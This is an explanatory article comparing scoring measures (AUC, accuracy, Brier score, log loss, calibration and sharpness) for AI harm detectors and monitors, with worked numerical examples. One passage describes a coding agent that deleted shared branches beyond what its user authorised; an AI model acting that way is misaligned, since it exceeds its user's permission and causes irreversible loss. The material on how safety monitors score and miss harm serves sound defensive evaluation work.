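# Choosing between AI harm detectors: proper scoring rules, AUC and accuracy compared

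## What harm detectors output and how they are scored

A harm detector is a classifier that takes a piece of text or a proposed action and returns a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use detectors to check what users type, what the model writes, and what an agent is about to do on a computer. Many detectors are guard models, which are language models further trained to classify content. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that take a larger model's internal activations as input, or monitors, which check another model's work as it goes along. Developers can compare detectors using several standard measures, but these can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders.

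### Prompts, responses and actions

The simplest item to score is a prompt. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of guard models from IBM. Its example of a prompt that the detector should flag is a question about how to work out a phone's PIN code.

A finished response needs its own score, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from the zoo. The recommendation falls under criminal planning, one of the categories in the paper's safety policy. A detector that scores responses normally takes the prompt as input too, since a response like "yes, go ahead" means little without it.

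Agent actions are the newest kind of item. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a user's machine, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks commands that could do real damage before they run. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and nobody could undo the deletion, so the classifier should block it. The command is an ordinary one, but it is harmful here because it goes beyond what the user authorised, so the classifier's input includes the user's messages as well as the agent's commands. The research system *StepGuard* (2026) similarly has a guard that inspects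 each tool call before execution and sends unsafe calls back to the agent with feedback.

### From tokens to a probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. If a developer has trained a guard model to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", the logits of those two tokens already contain a graded verdict. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn them into a probability with the softmax function:

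p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

Suppose the logit is 3.2 for "unsafe" and 1.0 for "safe". The exponentials are about 24.5 and 2.7, so the probability of harm is 24.5 / (24.5 + 2.7), or 0.90. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same calculation for guard models in general, whose labels may instead be "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful".

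Developers vary this calculation, which changes the resulting probability. Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of every token containing "yes" or "no" among the 20 most probable, so that "Yes" and "yes" count together. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of whichever label the model wrote, without rescaling the two labels' probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives 0.5 to "unsafe", 0.3 to "safe" and the rest to stray tokens, the *TWGuard* method yields 0.5 and Wang and Li's yields 0.625. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025), an image detector, divides the log-likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" by a temperature before exponentiating, and adds a small smoothing constant. With a temperature of 2 and no smoothing, the 0.90 above becomes 0.75. Every other item's probability would also move toward 0.5, but the items would stay in the same order.

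None of these steps checks the number against outcomes. A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed rates, so that about 30% of the items it scores at 0.3 are harmful. A softmax only guarantees a number between 0 and 1. Developers can correct poor calibration by recalibration, which uses labelled data to map the scores to new probabilities without changing the detector. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their study partly because those services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

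*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector made by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm. The highest can serve as the overall score. The paper also describes a problem with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before their verdict. Their verdict probabilities tend to fall close to 0 or 1. Such scores are polarised, whether or not the outcomes justify that certainty. Other detectors are built to write a label. The detector in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". A strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe and a loose mode treats them as safe, which amounts to a choice of two thresholds.

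A threshold turns a score into a decision. Wang and Li flag an item if p(unsafe) is at or above a threshold τ, and suggest setting τ to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless items. Ovalle and colleagues use 0.5 by default, but advise teams to adjust it using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

### Six items, scored every way

Here is an invented detector's output on six items, along with the truth about each.

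| Item | Score (p) | Harmful? (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes (1) |
| 2 | 0.8 | no (0) |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes (1) |
| 4 | 0.3 | no (0) |
| 5 | 0.2 | no (0) |
| 6 | 0.1 | no (0) |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 2/6 or 33%. The detector does not affect it.

Once someone sets a threshold, every item lands in one of four groups: harmful and flagged (a hit), harmful and unflagged (a miss), harmless and flagged (a false alarm), or harmless and unflagged (a correct pass). The usual decision measures are ratios of these counts:

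- Detection rate = hits / (hits + misses). Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The miss rate is one minus this.
- False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes), also known as the false positive rate.
- Accuracy = (hits + correct passes) / all items.
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of flags that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), the harmonic mean of the two.

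F1 is often the main score reported for guard models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for these models, reports it along with the miss and false alarm rates. The measures have the following values on the six items at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 2/2 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| False alarm rate | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% |
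| Accuracy | 5/6 = 83% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Precision | 2/3 = 67% | 1/1 = 100% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The lower threshold produces one false alarm and the higher one produces one miss. Accuracy is the same in both columns because it gives both errors the same weight, although for most uses they are very different mistakes.

A detection rate on its own is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the action classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a detection rate of 89%. That count includes only dangerous commands, so the rate doesn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A common remedy is to compare detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. For each model, Ovalle and colleagues use the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of safe items. If no false alarms were allowed,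 the threshold for the six items would have to be just above 0.8, and the detection rate would be 50%.

AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all harmful–harmless pairs

Two harmful and four harmless items make eight pairs. Item 1 scores higher than all four harmless items, and item 3 scores higher than three of them but lower than item 2. The harmful item therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold falls. It is also commonly called AUROC. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that scores every harmful item above every harmless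 one gets 1.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, works on the probabilities themselves. It is the mean squared error between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The six squared errors are 0.01, 0.64, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They sum to 0.95, so the Brier score is 0.158. Lower is better, and two thirds of the total comes from item 2, the harmless item at 0.8. Log loss has the same purpose and a harsher penalty for confident mistakes:

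Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The log loss here is 0.485. A single harmful item with a stated probability of exactly 0 would make it infinite, whereas one item can add at most 1 to the sum in the Brier score.

The last measure, expected calibration error or ECE, looks at calibration alone. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each item's confidence is the probability of the class the detector chose, so item 4, at 0.3, is a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.7. One sorts the items into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

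ECE = Σ (items in group / N) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

With groups 0.1 wide, the six items give an ECE of 0.25, but with groups 0.2 wide, the same scores give 0.15. The choice of groups matters less with thousands of items. A bigger limitation is that ECE doesn't measure how well a detector separates harmful items from harmless ones. A detector that gave every item here the base rate of one third would call them all safe with 67% confidence and be right 67% of the time. Its ECE would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

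### What "proper" means

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if reporting any other probability gives a worse one.

Take an item whose true chance of harm is 0.3. One can picture a hundred prompts that look alike to the detector, of which thirty turn out to be harmful. If the detector gives the honest probability, 0.3, the expected Brier score is

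0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.210

If it exaggerates and gives 0.6, the expected score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.048 + 0.252 = 0.300

Exaggerating in the other direction, to a flat 0, also costs 0.300. This is no coincidence. Write q for the true chance and p for the stated one, and the expected score simplifies to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on the item. The second is the squared difference between p and q, which is zero only when they are equal. (Over a whole dataset, similar algebra splits the Brier score into calibration and sharpness. Sharpness is how widely the true harm rates for the detector's different scores spread around the base rate.) Expected log loss is also lowest when p equals q. It is 0.611 for an honest report of 0.3 and 0.795 for an exaggerated report of 0.6.

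Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One example is the average distance between p and y, without squaring. If the true probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while reporting 0 gives 0.30. A developer who tuned a detector on this score would push its probabilities to 0 or 1.

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't distinguish between probabilities on the same side of the threshold. If 30% of a group of items are harmful, a detector that correctly gives each one 0.3 scores no better than a detector that gives each one 0.01, because both leave every item unflagged and are right 70% of the time. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks items, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

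### Three answers to one question

Which detector looks better can depend on the measure. Suppose a developer replaces each of the six scores with its square, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.6 becomes 0.36. The Brier score improves from 0.158 to 0.144. AUC stays at 0.875, because squaring keeps the scores in the same order. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 83% to 67%, because item 3's score is now below the threshold.

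One option is to score the probability with a proper scoring rule, because people who use a detector need a number they can weigh against the consequences they face. By that standard, the squared version is better. Another is to score the ranking with AUC, which rates the two versions equally. Supporters of AUC can point out that the squared version flags exactly the same items at a threshold of 0.3 as the original does at 0.5, so the threshold caused the loss of accuracy, not the detector. A third option is to score decisions at a chosen threshold, since a deployed system either blocks an item or lets it through. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the original is better because the squared version lets a harmful item through.

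## How the Brier score splits into calibration and sharpness

Squaring the six scores in the earlier example improved the Brier score but left AUC unchanged. This can happen because the Brier score depends on two separate properties, calibration and sharpness. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to measure each in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and his split is now a standard tool in weather forecasting.

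### Murphy's split

Take all the items to which a detector gives the same score. Write p for the probability it states for them, r for the share of them that are harmful, and Y for each item's outcome, coded 0 or 1. An item with true chance of harm q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as the earlier calculation showed. Within this group the chance is r, so the group's average score is

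r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

Averaging over all items, with E for the average, gives

Brier = E[(p − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)]

The second part still mixes the detector's merits with the base rate. Call the base rate b. Every item belongs to some group, so r averages out to b, and the variance of r is E[r²] − b². Therefore

E[r(1 − r)] = b − E[r²] = b(1 − b) − Var(r)

An outcome that equals 1 with frequency b has variance b(1 − b), so this last quantity is Var(Y), and the full split is

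Brier = E[(p − r)²] − Var(r) + Var(Y)

The first term is miscalibration, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and true rates, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated detector. The second is sharpness, which is subtracted, so more sharpness means a lower (better) Brier score. Sharpness is zero if the harm rate is the same at every score, because the scores then carry no information. The third is the difficulty of the data, which is the same for every detector on a given test set. Forecasters usually call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, although a higher "reliability" term means worse calibration.

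Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same result as Murphy's long derivation by comparing three sets of probabilities: the detector's original probabilities, the same ones after recalibration (each p replaced by its r), and the base rate for every item. Miscalibration is how much the Brier score improves when r replaces p. Sharpness is how much better r scores than the base rate, and difficulty is the Brier score of the base rate. The same subtractions work with log loss or any other proper scoring rule.

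"Difficulty" is a slightly misleading name for Var(Y), which depends only on the base rate. It is 0.25 if half the items are harmful, 0.09 if 10% are and about 0.01 if 1% are. A test set of crude insults and a test set of carefully disguised attacks are equally difficult by this measure if they contain the same share of harmful items. Raw Brier scores from test sets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare. If 1% of items are harmful, a detector with no skill can get an excellent-looking Brier score of about 0.01 by giving every item a 1% probability of harm.

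Nor is Var(Y) a floor that no detector can get below. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use a different split to locate the floor. Let q now be the true chance of harm given everything in the detector's input. Then

Brier = E[(p − r)²] + E[(r − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The middle term measures the information lost when the detector reduces the input to one score. In the paper's example, half the items have a 0.9 chance of being positive and half have a 0.1 chance, and the classifier gives every item 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but 0.16 of its 0.25 Brier score comes from lost information. The remaining 0.09 is uncertainty that the input could not have resolved.

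Recalibration can reduce only the first of the three terms. Reducing the second requires a different detector or a different score from the same detector, and reducing the third requires better input. Including the user's messages improves the input to the Claude Code classifier, because a classifier that sees only commands cannot learn what the user authorised, however much it is trained.

### Two calibrated detectors

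Two invented detectors, A and B, illustrate the split. Each scores 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and gives only two different scores.

| | Items | Harmful | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper group | 400 | 90 | 0.225 |
| A, lower group | 600 | 10 | 0.0167 |
| B, upper group | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| B, lower group | 960 | 60 | 0.0625 |

Both detectors are perfectly calibrated, because each group's score equals the share of its items that are harmful (90/400 = 0.225 for A's upper group, for example, and 60/960 = 0.0625 for B's lower group). But they are useful in different ways. A's upper group contains nearly all the harmful items, along with 310 harmless ones. B identifies 40 harmful items with no false positives, but leaves the other 60 in the same group as all the harmless items.

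A ranks the items better than B, as measured by AUC. The 100 harmful and 900 harmless items form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. A puts 90 × 590 = 53,100 of these pairs in the right order and ties on 33,800. Each tie counts as half, so A's AUC is (53,100 + 16,900) / 90,000, or 0.778. B puts 40 × 900 = 36,000 in the right order and ties on the other 54,000, for an AUC of 0.700.

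For the Brier score, miscalibration is zero and the difficulty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both, so only sharpness matters:

Sharpness of A = 0.4 × (0.225 − 0.1)² + 0.6 × (0.0167 − 0.1)² = 0.0104

Sharpness of B = 0.04 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.96 × (0.0625 − 0.1)² = 0.0338

B is more than three times as sharp as A, almost entirely because of the 40 items at probability 1. These items are far from the base rate, and squaring the distance gives them extra weight. B has the better Brier score, 0.056 against 0.080 for A, and the better log loss, 0.224 against 0.264.

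B is also more accurate at a threshold of 0.5, classifying 940 items correctly. None of A's scores reach 0.5, so A flags nothing and is right only about the 900 harmless items.

Now suppose B assigns 0.3 to its lower group instead of 0.0625. Anyone who trusted this number would expect 288 harmful items in the group, but it contains 60. AUC stays at 0.700 because the two groups are still in the same order. Sharpness is also unchanged, because r doesn't depend on the assigned probability and is still 0.0625. Miscalibration rises from zero to 0.96 × (0.3 − 0.0625)² = 0.054, and the Brier score nearly doubles to 0.110. Assigning the base rate to every item would score 0.090, so B's probabilities are now worse than having no detector, even though B still identifies 40 harmful items without error.

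| | A | B | B stating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Sharpness | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Difficulty | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| Brier skill score | 0.116 | 0.375 | −0.227 |
| AUC | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 90% | 94% | 94% |

The Brier skill score in the table puts the comparison with the base rate into one number:

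Skill = 1 − Brier / Var(Y) = (sharpness − miscalibration) / difficulty

A perfect detector has a skill of 1, one that always predicts the base rate has a skill of 0, and one with negative skill does worse than predicting the base rate. For a calibrated detector, skill is sharpness divided by difficulty, so skill and sharpness rank calibrated detectors in the same order on any one test set.

Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever forecast people would otherwise use, and that a long-run average, such as the base rate, is often too easy to beat. In an example with forecasts of European summer temperatures, Siegert replaced the long-run average with a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature, and the resolution term fell by almost half. The example used a score related to the Brier score but designed for continuous quantities. By the same reasoning, a company that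 already runs a detector could use that detector's probabilities as the reference when it tests a new one.

### Polarised scores can look sharp

You can measure a detector's sharpness from its scores alone only when it is calibrated, because p and r are then the same. Such a detector is sharper when its scores are near 0 and 1 than when they are near the base rate. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes sharpness this way, but compares detectors on it only when both are calibrated.

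If a detector is miscalibrated, the variance of its stated probabilities can be very different from its sharpness. Suppose detector A states 1 for its upper group and 0 for its lower group. The variance of its stated probabilities rises from 0.010 to 0.24, but its sharpness is still 0.010 because the groups contain the same items, with true harm rates of 0.225 and 0.0167. Miscalibration rises from zero to 0.240, and the Brier score is now 0.32. Counting the errors gives the same score, since each of the 310 false alarms and 10 misses has a squared error of 1, and 320 / 1,000 is 0.32.

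This matters for guard models that reason before they answer, since their verdict probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. Such probabilities alone don't show whether a detector is poor or very good. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example of extreme probabilities scoring well in forecasts of strong solar flares, where one forecaster issued only probabilities of 0 and 1 and still had by far the best Brier score among 17 forecasters. Flares of that class occurred on only about 15 of the 431 days compared (3.5%), so a few lucky forecasts could have improved its score a lot. Its log loss was infinite because at least one of its forecasts was wrong.

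Sharpness depends only on r, so it can also be computed for detectors that give no probabilities. For Qwen3Guard, one can compute the harm rate for each of its three labels and then the variance of those rates. But miscalibration is undefined until someone assigns a probability to each label.

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores, such as temperature scaling, changes miscalibration but not sharpness. It can fix the version of B that outputs 0.3, because that version's two groups are still as informative as the original's. It cannot turn A into B, because assigning a new score to A's upper group does not separate its 90 harmful items from its 310 harmless ones.

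Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that averaging several perfectly calibrated classifiers generally gives a score that isn't calibrated, although the average may well be sharper than any of the individual classifiers. A team that builds an ensemble should therefore recalibrate the combined score, even if it has already recalibrated each detector. A score can also be miscalibrated when its average stated probability equals the base rate. If A stated 0.175 for its upper group and 0.05 for its lower group, the average would equal the base rate of 0.1, but both numbers would be wrong.

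### Estimating the terms from test data

A and B each give only two different scores, so we can find the harm rate at each score by counting the harmful items. But most guard models that turn logits into probabilities rarely give two items the same score. If every score is unique, each group of items with the same score contains one item, and its harm rate is either 0 or 1. Sharpness in Murphy's formula then equals Var(Y), its maximum, even if the scores are random.

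The usual fix is to sort the scores into bins, say ten bins 0.1 wide, and treat each bin as a group. But the terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because items within a bin have different stated probabilities. The results also depend on the choice of bins, as ECE does. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, illustrate this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. They plotted observed frequency against stated probability for one forecasting method using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three plots were drastically different.

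Their alternative, which they call CORP, lets the data choose the bins. It rests on one assumption, that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of harm. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing set of harm rates that best fits the outcomes, and a simple procedure called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it:

1. Sort the items by score and give each its own group, with a harm rate of 0 or 1.
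2. Wherever a lower-scoring group has a higher harm rate than the next group up, merge the two and use their pooled rate.
3. Repeat until the rates never fall as the score rises.

In the earlier example, the outcomes of the six items, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The only pair out of order is the harmful item at 0.6 and the harmless one at 0.8. Merging them gives both a rate of 0.5, so the recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their Brier score is 0.083, compared with 0.158 for the original scores and 0.222 for predicting the base rate for every item. Miscalibration is therefore 0.158 − 0.083 = 0.075, and sharpness is 0.222 − 0.083 = 0.139.

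Squaring the scores keeps their order, so recalibration gives the same probabilities. The squared scores' sharpness is also 0.139, but their miscalibration is 0.061. The whole improvement in the Brier score came from calibration, which is why AUC didn't change.

With CORP, the terms always add up exactly to the Brier score, and neither miscalibration nor sharpness can be negative. If a detector gives only a few distinct scores and their harm rates rise with the score, as with A and B, CORP gives the same result as Murphy's decomposition. The recalibrated probabilities are also the best non-decreasing ones for every proper scoring rule, so the same fit works for log loss. Merging can turn a wrongly ordered pair into a tie. In the six-item example, this raises AUC from 0.875 on the original scores to 0.938 on the recalibrated ones.

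The rain forecasts show what the split is good for. The difficulty was 0.244 for all of them.

| Forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather-centre ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

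The ensemble comes from one of the best forecasting centres in the world, but it has the worst Brier score of the four forecasts, worse than always stating the observed frequency of rain. It is still the second sharpest. With ideal recalibration, its Brier score would be 0.244 − 0.044 = 0.200, second only to the logistic model, which would score 0.188 on the same basis. The ensemble is therefore a poor choice as it stands, but worth serious consideration for anyone able to recalibrate it.

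The recalibration is ideal only in hindsight, because CORP fits it to the same outcomes it then uses for scoring. In practice, a team would fit the map on one labelled sample and apply it to new items, with somewhat worse results. The difference matters most in small samples, where some scores will be out of line with the outcomes by chance. CORP will then show some miscalibration even for a detector that is perfectly calibrated in the long run, and a little sharpness even for a useless one. The estimates for the six items above therefore only illustrate the arithmetic.

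For a detector with continuous scores, the error in the estimated harm rates shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. For a detector with a few fixed scores, halving it takes four times as much. Dimitriadis and colleagues also provide a way to judge whether an apparent miscalibration is real. Their method simulates many sets of outcomes on the assumption that the stated probabilities are right, reruns the fit on each, and checks whether the real curve falls outside the range where 90% of the simulated curves lie. It assumes that the items are independent, so a test set with many rewordings of the same attack would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

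### When ranking and sharpness disagree

AUC and sharpness both ignore calibration and reward a detector for separating harmful items from harmless ones, but they can rank detectors differently. Detector A has the higher AUC, while detector B is much sharper.

The reason is the shape of their ROC curves. A's curve rises to a detection rate of 90% at a false alarm rate of 34%. B's reaches 40% with no false alarms and then climbs slowly. Flagging a random portion of the items with tied scores gives the points in between. At a false alarm rate of 5%, B catches 43% of harmful items and A catches 13%. The curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 20%, and above that A catches more.

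If the curves didn't cross, there would be no conflict. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that, for two calibrated detectors, three statements are equivalent:

- One detector's ROC curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere.
- Its probabilities are more spread out towards 0 and 1, in a strict sense that covers the whole distribution and not only its variance.
- At every risk threshold its expected cost is at least as low as the other's, and at some threshold it is lower.

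The first statement implies a higher AUC, the second implies greater sharpness, and the third implies that the Brier score and every other proper score are at least as good. Merging two of a calibrated detector's groups into one, with the pooled harm rate, shows why the three statements are true together. The merger cuts a corner off the ROC curve, which lowers AUC. It also replaces two different harm rates with their average, which lowers the variance of r.

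The same happens when a detector loses part of its information. In one of the paper's constructed examples, four calibrated forecasters use four, three, two and one of the same independent clues. The fewer clues a forecaster uses, the lower its ROC curve and the less sharp its forecasts. So if a new version of a detector makes full use of the old version's information and some additional information, its AUC and sharpness should both go up.

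When the curves cross, neither detector is sharper in the strict sense. The variance of r can still rank them, but the ranking depends on how it weights each part of the curve. AUC uses different weights, so the two measures may disagree. For uncalibrated detectors, the same test applies to the ROC curves of their recalibrated scores.

Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, makes these weights explicit. Let J be the detection rate minus the false alarm rate at a given cutoff. It is zero if the detector flags everything or nothing, and it would be 1 at the best cutoff of a perfect detector. Baranovski shows that both measures are built on averages of J over cutoffs:

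AUC = ½ + average of J, with cutoffs weighted by where the scores lie

Skill of a calibrated detector = average of J, with every risk threshold from 0 to 1 weighted equally

The first kind of average gives equal weight to flagging the top 10% of items, the top 20%, and so on. The second gives equal weight to flagging everything with a true chance of harm above 10%, everything above 20%, and so on. (The second identity requires r to rise with the score, or at least never to fall.)

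A and B can be checked by hand because each has only one cutoff that separates any items, the one between its two groups. At that cutoff, J is 0.900 − 0.344 = 0.556 for A and 0.400 − 0 = 0.400 for B. For any detector with two scores, this cutoff has a weight of one half in the AUC average, however many items are in each group. The AUC is therefore 0.5 + 0.556 / 2 = 0.778 for A and 0.5 + 0.400 / 2 = 0.700 for B.

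For skill, the weight is the width of the range of risk thresholds at which someone would use the cutoff. The harm rate is 0.225 in A's upper group and 0.0167 in its lower group. A person with a risk threshold between those numbers would flag only the upper group. With a higher threshold they would flag nothing, and with a lower one they would flag everything. The range is 0.208 wide, so A's skill is 0.208 × 0.556 = 0.116. B's range runs from 0.0625 to 1, so its skill is 0.9375 × 0.400 = 0.375. Both values match the table.

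So A's one cutoff is better than B's, but it is useful to fewer people. Whether that should count against A depends on who will use the detector. Baranovski notes that the skill score gives a 90% threshold the same weight as a 5% one, even for a decision maker who only ever uses one of them. Weighting thresholds equally means averaging over all trade-offs between false alarms and misses as if they were equally likely, and an operator who would rather check ten harmless prompts than miss one harmful one doesn't need most of that range.

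The skill score of a calibrated detector equals its average probability among positive cases minus its average among negative ones, as Stern (2023) shows for models of medical risk. For A this is 0.204 − 0.088 = 0.116, and for B it is 0.4375 − 0.0625 = 0.375. The formula is unreliable for uncalibrated detectors, because exaggerated probabilities widen the gap between the two averages. It would give 0.556 for the polarised version of A, which outputs only 0 and 1, although that detector's actual skill score is far below zero.

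Stern's calculations also suggest that disagreements as large as the one between A and B are unusual. If a calibrated model's probabilities follow one of several simple, smooth distributions, then AUC is approximately

½ + 0.28 × SD / [b(1 − b)]

where SD is the standard deviation of the probabilities, or the square root of sharpness. At a fixed base rate, AUC and sharpness then rise together. The approximation holds up to an AUC of about 0.75 for the more realistic distributions, and beyond that AUC rises more slowly. For A the formula gives 0.82, not far from the true 0.778. For B it gives 1.07, which is impossible. B's probabilities are nothing like a smooth distribution, since 96% of them sit at one low value and the rest at 1. A real detector might look like this if it recognised one kind of harm perfectly, such as known attack strings, and was nearly blind to the others.

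The available evidence from real forecasts supports this. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) plotted AUC against the Brier score and against its sharpness term for the entries in a forecasting contest. AUC tracked the sharpness term closely and the whole Brier score only weakly. They give no correlation coefficients, and they refer to a solar flare contest in the text but a social-science contest on predicting job training in the caption. Still, we would expect this pattern from the split, because contest entries vary a good deal in calibration, which affects the Brier score but not AUC.

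The same paper's figures for a more common class of solar flare show how much this can matter. Forecasts from Trinity College Dublin had a Brier score of 0.193, worse than the Korean Space Weather Agency's 0.184. The Dublin forecasts were sharper (0.052 against 0.035) but more miscalibrated (0.034 against 0.007). With ideal recalibration of both, Dublin would have had the better score, 0.159 against 0.176.

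## The case for scoring the probability

The Brier score adds miscalibration and subtracts sharpness, treating a unit of each as equally important. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give a reason to accept that equal treatment in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They argue that a measure should reflect how bad a detector's mistakes will be for the people who act on its scores. Those people differ in how they weigh a false alarm against a miss, and whoever chooses the detector often doesn't know which weights will apply. The measure should therefore average over the possible weights, and the Brier score is one such average.

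### What a wrong decision costs

Only the relative loss from the two mistakes affects the choice, so we can scale the two losses to sum to 1. A false alarm then has a loss of c, a miss has a loss of 1 − c, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. At c = 0.5 the mistakes are equally bad. At c = 0.1 a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at c = 0.01 it is 99 times as bad.

Flores and colleagues take this model from a 1922 paper on weather warnings, in which acting on a warning always costs C and failing to act before a storm causes a loss of L. The cost ratio c is C/L. If having a person review a flagged conversation costs $2 and an unreviewed harmful conversation does $100 of damage, c is 0.02. Reviewing a harmful conversation also costs $2, but no decision could have avoided that, so the model counts only the excess, which is $2 for a false alarm and $98 for a miss.

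Over N items, the average cost is

Cost(c) = c × (false alarms / N) + (1 − c) × (misses / N)

The best threshold follows from comparing the two options for one item. If its true chance of harm is q, flagging it has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and letting it through has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Flagging is at least as good when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q

The term −cq appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves c ≤ q. If the detector is calibrated, the user can use its score as q and should flag every item that scores c or above. Flores and colleagues prove the same result with calculus. As the threshold rises, false alarms fall and misses rise, and the total cost is lowest where the harm rate among items right at the threshold equals c.

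We can also use this result to infer from a threshold how bad a false alarm is assumed to be relative to a miss. If the scores are calibrated, the highest threshold that Wang and Li suggest, 0.7, suits someone who considers a false alarm more than twice as bad as a miss, which is an odd position for most safety teams.

This simple model can fail because it uses the same c for every item, even though missing a question about nerve agents is worse than missing an insult. A team whose detector scores each category of harm separately might want a separate c for each.

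### Matching the measure to the setting

Flores and colleagues sort the common measures by the kind of decision they suit. Their table, slightly reworded, is:

| | Each item decided separately | Fixed number of flags (top K) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Threshold known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision or recall among the top K |

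A guard model that blocks prompts belongs in the left column, because blocking one prompt doesn't reduce its capacity to block others. The right column applies to a team that can read only 200 conversations a day. If the team flags K items and P items are harmful, the total loss is cK + (1 − c)P minus the number of hits, so the detector with the most hits is best whatever c is.

Accuracy belongs in the lower left of the table because it equals 1 − 2 × Cost(0.5), which makes it the right measure if both mistakes are equally bad. AUC is in the upper right, for quotas that vary, and F1 isn't in the table. However, for a calibrated detector, AUC amounts to an average of costs with the detector's own scores as the cost ratios, which is the basis of the statistician David Hand's objection to it.

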